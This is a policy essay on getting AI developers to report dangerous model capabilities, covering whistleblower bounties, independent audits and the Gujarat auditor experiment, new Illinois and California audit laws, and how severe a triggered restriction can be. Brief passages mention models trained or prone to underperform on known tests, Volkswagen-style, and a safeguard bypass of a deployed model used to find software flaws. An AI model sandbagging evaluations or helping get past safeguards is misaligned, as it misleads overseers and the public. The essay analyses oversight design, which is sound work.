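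Congress could also weaken the existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Lori Trahan, who helped write the package, said it would make frontier safety laws like California's a federal matter. It is unclear whether the package would also override SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are part of California's labour code. If it did, and Grassley's bill failed, safety staff could lose the rights they gained in January.

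The European AI Office has opened a whistleblowing channel, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if nobody in their own government understands their concerns. That would be risky for an employee in California, because SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Her employer could argue that she had leaked its secrets abroad.

### Whether a bounty could cover the career cost

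Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill provides rewards for reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Congress later created a car-safety programme with the same percentages and minimum. An employee of an AI company could use the SEC programme only if the company had broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about a finding.

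Another route is the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and take a share of any money recovered. An employee might have a case if Larkfield lied about its test results to win a federal contract for its model, but not if it kept quiet about the results and sold nothing to the government.

Suppose California added a 30% bounty to SB 53, and an employee thought her report had an even chance of leading to a fine. The table shows what she could expect.

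| Fine on Larkfield | Bounty if the case succeeds | Expected value to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum for one violation | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $6 million, the maximum for six violations | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| $13.3 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $10 billion, the penalty that would make Larkfield report | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

A bounty on a single violation would be worth less than a tenth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. Under the SEC's minimum, which requires a fine of more than $1 million, a fine of exactly $1 million would earn no bounty. The bounty would also reward delay. An employee who reported at the first violation could expect $150,000, but if she waited a year while Larkfield published a misleading report and sent the state four misleading summaries, she could expect six times as much. At the other extreme, a bounty of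 $3 billion would be more than anyone needs to compensate them for a lost career.

A fixed payment would avoid both problems. The state could pay $5 million for a report that revealed a concealed finding, whatever the size of the fine, and reduce the payment for each month that the employee had waited without good reason. If this raised the chance of reporting from 3% to 10% for each of ten people, the chance that at least one would report would rise from about 26% to about 65%, and the penalty needed to make Larkfield report would fall from $11.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

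It is hard to know whether money would have that much effect. In the cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, a reward reduced the number of cartels barely more than a waiver had, but the students risked nothing beyond the game, whereas an AI researcher risks her career, friendships and shares. Some researchers may care enough about safety to report without a reward if they felt protected, and others might worry that taking money would make them look greedy.

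### Weak tests and false reports

An employee can show that a finding exists by pointing to the record of it, but a deliberately weak test is much harder to prove. Larkfield's testers stopped at sixteen break-ins when two more weeks would have produced twenty-three, but an employee who says so is only predicting what the extra work would have found. Larkfield can reply that it had a schedule, that every test has to end at some point, and that its experts thought sixteen was a fair result.

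She would have a stronger case with messages showing that managers expected a higher score and cancelled the work for that reason. But collecting them could get her fired. SB 53 protects her when she discloses information to the right people, but it doesn't say whether she may copy internal files to do so. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information.

An authority with its own testers could ask less of the employee, who would only have to say where Larkfield had stopped work, which tools were unfinished and how many attempts the model had been allowed. The authority could then do the remaining two weeks of work itself. If the model then broke into twenty-three networks, nobody would need to prove what Larkfield's managers had been thinking.

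Bounties would also attract mistaken and dishonest reports. To someone who has already left Larkfield on bad terms, even a 2% chance of a $5 million payment is worth $100,000. If an authority received sixty reports a year and needed two experts for three weeks to check each one, the work would occupy about seven people full time and might confirm three findings. An authority that couldn't hire them might miss evidence it already held, as the car-safety regulator did when it had the evidence of GM's faulty ignition switch in its files for years. Ganz and Koch report that California's attorney general has said he is hiring an AI expert, a first step toward building such a staff.

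Paying only after the authority has confirmed a finding would discourage some weak claims, and punishing people who lie would discourage others. But punishing honest mistakes would scare off the testers the authority most wants to hear from, since they are often unsure what a result means.

### Secrecy outside and inside the company

A report about a biological capability could contain the prompts or methods that make the model dangerous. California therefore exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. State officials may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to public safety and security. Luskin wants clearer guarantees of confidentiality for the employees. An authority could reduce the danger further by telling people to report the result and leave out the method until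 someone with suitable clearance asks for it.

The fear of leaks is also a reason to give employees a trustworthy official channel. An employee who believes that a model could help terrorists and that her government won't listen may go to a journalist. The journalist might handle the details responsibly, but would probably have less secure systems than a government and more reason to publish.

Companies may respond to whistleblower laws by telling fewer people. In the example above, a $5 million payment raised the chance of a report from 26% to 65% when ten people knew about the finding. If Larkfield told only three people, the chance would fall to about 27%, almost the same as with ten people and no payment. The secrecy would also make the model more dangerous, because the engineers who protect it from thieves might not know what a thief could do with it.

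Larkfield couldn't always hide test results from its own safety researchers, because dozens of people may build a test, run it and maintain the computers it uses, and they talk to one another. A company that hid results this way would also find it harder to hire good safety researchers.

Lawyers can limit what a company records without hiding anything from its staff. A checklist for in-house lawyers on Mondaq advises AI companies to define terms that SB 53 leaves undefined, such as "discover", which starts the deadline for reporting an incident, and to have their top lawyer review every incident report. This is ordinary legal advice, and the checklist also recommends making sure contracts let covered employees report freely. But a company could use the definition and the review to decide that it hasn't discovered an incident until a lawyer agrees, and staff who know that lawyers will read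 everything may stop writing down their doubts.

SB 53 does little to stop a developer from discarding test logs or limiting who sees the results. The law requires developers to keep any information they redact from their published safety documents for five years, but sets no similar period for raw test logs. An authority could require developers to keep complete logs and a list of everyone with access to them. The authority would then know whom to question if the logs for a test were missing, or if only three people had seen the results of a test that thirty had worked on.

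## Whether outside testers can replace a developer's own report

Employees can reveal a finding only after someone at the company has made it. If the law required an outside body to test Larkfield's model, Larkfield would no longer decide whether to run the test, when to stop or how to describe the score. The tester could make a finding even if Larkfield disagreed with it.

An outside tester has much less reason than Larkfield to keep quiet, because it doesn't lose $3 billion when Larkfield has to halt. But Larkfield still loses that money, so it would like the test to miss the dangerous capability. Larkfield thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has the capability. Its expected loss is $540 million with a tester that would find the capability 90% of the time, and $300 million with one that would find it half the time. The weaker tester is therefore worth $240 million more to Larkfield,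 which is probably far more than any tester would charge. Mandatory testing works only if Larkfield has little say over who tests its model and what they can see.

### What a tester needs

Larkfield's model could score nine, sixteen or twenty-three break-ins, depending on how many attempts it had and how good its tools were. An outside team could get any of these scores, or close to zero if Larkfield gave it a version trained to refuse hacking requests. To get near twenty-three, the team needs several things from Larkfield:

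- **The model without its safeguards.** The tester also has to know that this is the model Larkfield's own staff use, and not a weaker copy.
- **Time before release.** Two days of access at the end of development would probably produce the nine.
- **Skill and tools.** Larkfield has spent months learning how to get the most out of its models. A tester without its software and notes would have to start from scratch.
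- **Records and people.** Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would let auditors see how a company trains its models and allocates its computing power, and interview its staff.
- **The right to report.** The tester must be able to tell the authority what it found without Larkfield's consent.

Testers rarely get all of this. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. A developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

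### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

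*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that nobody trusted, despite its formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, and plants in the study that kept the old system paid about $480 on average. Doing the work properly cost roughly $800 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

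Working with the regulator, the researchers assigned 473 plants at random to two groups. The 240 plants in one group kept the old system. The other 233 got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
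4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

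| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke) just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks that found particulates just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some readings still clustered just below the limit.

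The same audit firms were more honest when the plant wasn't their customer, so better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues think plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the study it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

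The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could add a bribe to the flat fee if nobody checked the readings, and re-checks would do little if auditors could still win contracts by being known as lenient. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped separately. The new system also didn't lead more plants to file audits. Roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it.

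The most useful result for AI is that the re-checks put pressure on the auditors, who had little to gain from lying. Suppose an authority instead checked Larkfield directly by repeating one in five of its tests. If that were the only way to discover a concealed finding, and a late restriction cost Larkfield as much as an early one, the penalty for concealment would have to reach $12 billion before Larkfield reported. But a testing firm that expected to earn $20 million from future evaluations might be honest just to keep its licence.

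But the large sums in AI also make testers easier to corrupt. With one test in five repeated, a testing firm that went easy on Larkfield would face an expected loss of $4 million, while a weak test could be worth $240 million to Larkfield. Larkfield could sway the firm without an outright bribe, by hinting at a large research grant or at jobs for the testers. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a pool wouldn't prevent this, so an authority would also need rules on gifts and later employment.

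Re-checks are also harder to interpret in AI. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges used the same technology and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. If two teams test Larkfield's model and one gets nine break-ins while the other gets twenty-three, the second team may just be better at breaking in.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Volkswagen did something similar with software, selling diesel cars that detected the official American emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

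The official test measured the cars' emissions correctly, but Volkswagen's software lowered those emissions during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that they emitted more than in the test. When California's air regulator followed this up, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. The company admitted to using the software in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models.

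An AI developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, or send the tester a version with some of its abilities removed. Testers can guard against this by writing new tasks, keeping them secret and comparing the results with how the model performs in the company's daily work. A model may also underperform on tests without anyone at the company intending it.

The FAA let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX airliner on its behalf, so the agency didn't have to examine every part itself. During development, Boeing extended MCAS, a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down, so that it also worked at low speeds. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.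 Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing couldn't sell the 737 MAX without the FAA's approval, but the people deciding what pilots had to learn depended on Boeing to explain how the aircraft worked. An AI authority would have the same weakness if it let Larkfield's staff certify the model, or if its own testers only watched demonstrations Larkfield chose.

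### Illinois's audits

DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's main duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, but the developer may make it read documents on the premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material deviations and assess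 the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work.

Larkfield could easily pass an audit, because it decides what its framework promises and the auditor checks whether it kept those promises. Suppose the framework promises a test on forty networks with up to ten attempts at each. If Larkfield allowed only one attempt, the auditor should catch it. But Larkfield ran the test as promised, and its model scored sixteen. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to ask what two more weeks would have produced.

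Illinois also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The act forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that reports problems at Larkfield in 2028 may not be hired again in 2029, and nobody routinely repeats its checks. Gujarat's old system had similar rules.

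Larkfield must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. Under the audit clause, those authorities get a redacted version even when they ask for access, and the redactions could hide the passage the state most needs to read. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records law, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one.

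### California's auditor laws

California has started by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. One of them, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law states that no developer has to hire one.

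*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary. McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert report on AI.

These organisations may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year they must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the state and the legislature, but they don't have to report what they found in any developer's model. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider the fact that one of these organisations did an audit, though this doesn't settle the case. That gives developers a reason to buy an audit, and perhaps to choose an undemanding auditor.

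The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. People can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove it from the register. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor hoping to work at Larkfield could therefore finish a lenient report in May and apply in June.

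### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both promises are voluntary. Unless a law sets the terms, the companies and the evaluators can decide between themselves what the evaluators may see and whom they may tell.

The arrangement could still reveal more than an annual audit. An evaluator who sat with Larkfield's testers would see them stop at sixteen and could ask why. She could also learn about a model months before its release. But she would see her hosts every day and might come to share their view of what counts as a reasonable test. She would also need permission to tell an authority what she saw, and the law gives outside evaluators who speak up weaker protection than it gives staff.

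Government institutes also test models, usually by agreement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have examined models before release, and the UK institute's tests in July 2026 led to a public report within days. These institutes can claim more independence than a firm that needs Larkfield's business, and their staff can handle secret information about weapons. But a developer that doesn't like their questions may be able to offer less access next time.

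| Arrangement | Voluntary for the developer? | What it covers | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No, for large developers | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | The developer; the state and public see a redacted report |
| California's SB 813 | Yes | Risks of AI systems and models | No duty to send results to the state |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | The law regulates auditors, not developers | Auditors' registration, independence and conduct | The audited company |
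| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Whatever the company and evaluators agree | Whoever the agreement names |
| British and American government institutes | Usually | Capabilities and safeguards of particular models | The institute and the developer; the public sees some results |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Not yet in force | The whole company, including internal use of models | Company leaders and sometimes regulators; the public sees a summary |

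### A more demanding kind of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if nobody outside ever uses it. Auditors would check the company's claims against its own policies, regulations, and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Under those rules, an auditor could tell Larkfield that stopping after two weeks was poor practice, even if the framework allowed it.

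Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first, which they recommend for advanced AI generally, matches today's best auditing practice. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit can therefore make deception harder for now but can't rule it out.

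The proposal also addresses some of the problems seen in Gujarat. It calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the proposal. But those organisations would also have to answer to the new body, which makes the proposal look less self-serving.

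### Less skill than the developer

Even an honest, independent tester may be worse at finding dangerous capabilities than Larkfield's staff. Suppose Larkfield's own team would find a dangerous capability 90% of the time if it tested fully, and an outside team would find it 60% of the time. Replacing Larkfield's team with the outside team would then improve detection only if Larkfield tested fully and reported honestly less than two-thirds of the time.

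Using both teams reveals more dangerous capabilities than relying on either alone. If Larkfield tests and reports honestly half the time, its reports alone reveal 45% of them, the outsiders alone reveal 60%, and the two together reveal 78%. This assumes that a capability one team misses is no more likely to escape the other. The advantage shrinks if Larkfield relaxes its own testing because it expects others to look, or if it uses the outsiders' clean result as an excuse to stop. An authority could prevent the second problem by letting an outside test establish that a model has a dangerous capability, but never that it lacks one.

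It could also make Larkfield hand over its best tools and describe every method it has tried. That would raise the outsiders' score, but it would again depend on Larkfield's honesty, because Larkfield could leave out the one tool that matters and a tester who had never heard of that tool wouldn't know it was missing.

### Dependence on the developer's money

Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and the company that sells access to the model is often the one being examined. METR used about $400,000 in free access credits from OpenAI to investigate the role of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

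OpenAI deserves some credit for paying for an investigation of its own failure, but next time a company could refuse to pay, or pay only for a quick look. A central pool like the one in Gujarat would remove that choice. If five large developers each contributed $10 million a year, the pool could cover the computing costs of 125 investigations the size of the one OpenAI funded. That $50 million is less than 2% of what one restriction would cost Larkfield.

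Money alone won't produce enough good testers. Gujarat's regulator could draw on more than thirty audit firms, but few teams can test the most advanced AI models. Assigning testers at random would therefore give a developer the same one almost every year. MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise Illinois needs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California will also have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

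### Arriving too late

An outside test just before release comes too late to cover the period when only the company is using the model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that period lasted at least six weeks. A yearly audit can come even later. If Larkfield's staff start using a model in March and the auditor comes the following January, they will have used it for ten months, during which it could have been stolen.

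Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. They would also attach conditions to each audit's conclusions, so that a conclusion lapses when the system changes too much. For Larkfield, the first internal use of a substantially more capable model should also trigger a review, and testers should examine partly trained versions before then.

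Outsiders can't test a model unless they know it exists. Larkfield would have to tell the authority when it started a large training run and when its staff began using the resulting model. It has much less reason to hide these facts than to hide a dangerous capability, because on their own they wouldn't stop its work. They are also harder to hide, since a large training run occupies a data centre for weeks and many people work on it.

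## How severe a triggered restriction can be before reports stop

Outside testers learn more when the developer cooperates, and a developer is less willing to cooperate if a finding would stop its work. This limits how severe a triggered restriction can usefully be. A complete halt prevents more harm from each dangerous model the authority learns about, but it also means the authority will learn about fewer of them.

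### A model of the trade-off

Let s be the severity of the restriction, from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete halt). Suppose that a restriction of severity s averts a share s of the harm a dangerous model would do, and that a developer who finds a dangerous capability reports it with probability 1 − 0.8s. Every developer then reports when there is no restriction, and one in five reports when the restriction is a complete halt. The share of harm averted is s(1 − 0.8s).

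| Severity s | Chance of a report | Harm averted | Chance of a report with outside detection | Harm averted with outside detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.625 | 50% | 0.31 | 75% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.60 |

Without outside detection, the best severity is 0.625, which averts 31% of the harm. A complete halt averts 20%, no more than a restriction a quarter as severe.

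The last two columns assume that employees and outside testers have made concealment riskier, so the chance of a report is 1 − 0.4s. A complete halt is then the best choice and averts 0.60. When reporting falls linearly with severity, a halt is best if at least half of developers would still report under it. Backstops such as whistleblower protection and outside testing therefore let an authority impose stricter restrictions.

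They can do so even without persuading anyone to report. Suppose developers still report with probability 1 − 0.8s, but outsiders expose 30% of the concealed findings early enough for the authority to act. The best severity then rises to about 0.89, which averts 45% of the harm.

All of these curves are invented, and the best severity depends on their shape. Larkfield would switch abruptly from reporting to hiding. With a $5 billion penalty for concealment and a 30% chance of discovery, it will report a finding if the restriction costs up to $1.5 billion, which is half the cost of a full halt. It will hide the finding if the restriction costs more. If every developer were like Larkfield, the best severity would be 0.5.

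Reporting could also drop sharply under a mild restriction and then level off, because the developers still reporting are the ones that would report anyway. If the chance of a report is 1/(1 + 4s), it again falls from 100% to 20%, but a complete halt is now the best choice because milder restrictions already prevent most reports. An authority would therefore need to know how developers respond to moderate restrictions, which nobody has measured.

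### Evidence from disease outbreaks

A country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourism when other countries close their borders. Governments have struggled with this since the first international sanitary conference discussed cholera in 1851. According to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, the system that followed paired a duty to report disease with limits on health measures that harm trade. But *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that states still have a reason to conceal outbreaks, because other states can't credibly promise not to overreact. An AI developer might likewise doubt that a mild restriction would stay mild once its finding became public.

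The most useful figures concern meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many travellers could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly focused on countries where the disease was common. In 1996 the World Health Organization (WHO) began helping to supply subsidised vaccines to countries that could show their outbreaks had passed a set threshold.

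*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined how many of 54 African countries reported any cases under each policy. Compared with the trend before 1988, an extra 5.0% of countries, or two or three, stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rule. Once a report could bring vaccines, an extra 6.2% started reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar change.

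Saudi Arabia didn't enforce its rule strictly, so even a fairly mild restriction may have discouraged reports. Reports fell most steeply outside the "meningitis belt", the region historically prone to the disease, probably because countries outside the belt could more believably claim to have no cases. AI developers resemble those countries, because outsiders have little reason to doubt a developer that says it has found nothing.

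The study can't prove that the policies caused these changes. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as the 1987 outbreak passed, and the estimated fall shrinks to 3.4% a year when measles is used as a comparison. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, although Laxminarayan and colleagues note that this should have raised reporting most inside the belt, where it rose less.

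In 2005, states created a backstop for when countries don't report outbreaks by agreeing to let WHO publish what it knew even if the affected country refused to confirm it. WHO had lacked that authority during SARS. Its monitoring system picked up signs of what turned out to be SARS on November 27, 2002, but the Chinese government dismissed its request for information, and WHO could not publish without the country's consent. It issued its first global alert 15 weeks later. SARS reached 29 countries and may have cost the world economy $30–100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

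*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) reasons that the reform should have mattered most to countries that could expect harsh border closures and little help. Using 2,874 outbreak reports, Ge finds that reporting rose more after the reform in countries politically distant from the United States, which faced stronger travel bans during COVID-19. The model predicts this pattern when outside detection makes silence less attractive. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate varies more than fourfold with the statistical controls, and in one version it could be due to chance.

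People also fail to report for reasons other than fear of restrictions. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of reporting delays from 1996 to 2014, finds that both unwillingness and inability contribute. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists. Half said that staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, and 36% said the same of fear of economic damage. One described a cholera outbreak that a tourist town didn't want to declare. Only 20% thought that punishing people who fail to report would have a high impact. The sample was small and not random, and the survey concerned local officials, who have much less at stake than Larkfield's executives.

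### Less costly restrictions

An authority can keep more reports coming in by reducing the burden a restriction places on the developer without reducing safety by as much. One way is to match the restriction to the severity of the finding, requiring extra safeguards for a moderate finding and a halt only for an extreme one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would have companies plan incident responses ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

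Grading the restrictions moves the incentive to conceal to the highest step. If twenty break-ins required safeguards and thirty required a halt, Larkfield would readily report twenty-three but have a strong reason to count thirty-one as twenty-nine. Even so, the authority would learn about the model when Larkfield reported twenty-three and could start watching it closely, which it couldn't do if the first step were a halt.

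A time limit also helps, because a developer that doesn't know when a restriction will end has to allow for a long one. If a restriction costs Larkfield $250 million a week and hiding a finding has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, it will report as long as it expects the restriction to last no more than six weeks. If it thinks the restriction is equally likely to last four weeks or a year, the average is 28 weeks, which would cost $7 billion, more than the expected cost of hiding the finding.

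On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, and the company had to take both offline for every customer. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the order followed research in which Amazon staff found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a better filter to block this, and the government approved the models' return after a few weeks.

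Resumption was fairly simple, but Anthropic couldn't have known that on the first day. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the government had not clearly settled who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. Until those questions are answered, a developer can't estimate the consequences of a report.

The episode may also have changed how Anthropic described the danger. The company had launched an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as a turning point for cybersecurity. Provos (2026) writes in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that Anthropic stressed, once the restriction was in force, that less capable models could reproduce the reported results. A developer that wants a restriction lifted has a strong reason to emphasise this. The claim may also have been true, since Provos says he got similar results from two other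 Anthropic models and one from another company.

A time limit is dangerous if it expires before anyone has fixed the hazard. The authority could have the power to extend it, but developers would then count the chance of an extension as part of the cost. If Larkfield thought a six-week restriction had a one in four chance of lasting another six, it would expect to lose nearly $1.9 billion and would hide the finding. The authority could keep that chance low by publishing in advance what a developer must show before it may resume.

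An authority can restrict how a developer uses a model while letting training continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version of this in November 2026 to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

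This waiting period would apply to every new frontier model, whatever its tests found, so a developer could not avoid it by hiding a result. The developer might still hide a result to avoid an extension. The period would also delay safe models, and someone could still steal a model from the company's servers during the wait.

Governments often compensate farmers for animals destroyed to stop a disease. In *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs*, almost all the farmers surveyed said they would report scrapie, a fatal brain disease, even though the state would destroy their whole flock. Nearly all also said it was important that the government bore the cost. But people may not do what they say they would. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers* found that workers in Nepal broadly supported their government's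 control measures, yet only 4% said they had told the authorities about sick or dead birds. The study suggests inadequate compensation, stigma and not knowing how to report as possible reasons.

Payments also have to arrive quickly. *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* found that farmers in Vietnam waited from several months to more than a year for compensation after bird flu. Many had bought feed on credit due within two to four months, so they preferred to sell their birds.

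If hiding the finding had an expected cost of $1.5 billion, Larkfield would need $1.5 billion in compensation to accept a full restriction. Five developers could insure one another through a shared fund. If each had a 20% chance of a finding in a given year, the fund would pay out an average of $1.5 billion a year, or $0.3 billion per developer. But insured developers would have less reason to avoid building dangerous models. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* describes a proposal to give farmers separate incentives, with compensation to encourage them to protect their herds and fines to make them report the disease. An AI fund could similarly pay only developers that had strong security in place before the finding.

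### A default restriction on untested models

These measures encourage developers to report the dangerous capabilities they find, but a developer can still avoid finding them. An authority can remove most of the advantage of not looking by restricting any advanced model that its developer hasn't adequately tested.

Larkfield originally skipped its test because honest testing had an expected cost of $0.6 billion and the knowledge was worth only $0.4 billion. If an untested model faced the same $3 billion restriction as a dangerous one, Larkfield would lose $3 billion for certain by not testing. If it tested and reported honestly, it would have an 80% chance of avoiding the restriction. After subtracting the value of the knowledge, its expected loss would be $0.2 billion, which is $2.8 billion less than if it didn't test.

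Unlike a small flat fine, the rule also works for the models most likely to be dangerous. If Larkfield thinks there is a 90% chance that its model has the capability, honest testing has an expected cost of $2.7 billion. Subtracting the $1.8 billion that the knowledge is worth leaves a net loss of $0.9 billion, which is still much less than $3 billion. Larkfield therefore prefers to test honestly, because that gives it a one in ten chance of release instead of none.

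Larkfield could still run a token test. If it would otherwise test and report honestly, a token test becomes a bad choice once the authority has about a one in fifteen chance of recognising it, because the restriction costs fifteen times as much as the $0.2 billion for honest testing. The authority therefore needs someone who can tell a weak test from a strong one, though their judgment doesn't have to be perfect.

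A default restriction makes Larkfield test properly, but with a $5 billion penalty for concealment, Larkfield would still hide what it found. The authority would also need a larger penalty or outside testers who saw the result.

The rule could also discourage narrow readings if it treated an inconclusive result as no result. Larkfield couldn't release the model on the basis of sixteen break-ins and five crashed simulations, so it would want to fix the simulations and get a conclusive result. However, this would delay many safe models, because a company in Karnofsky's "grey zone" can't show that its model's risk is low however hard it tries.

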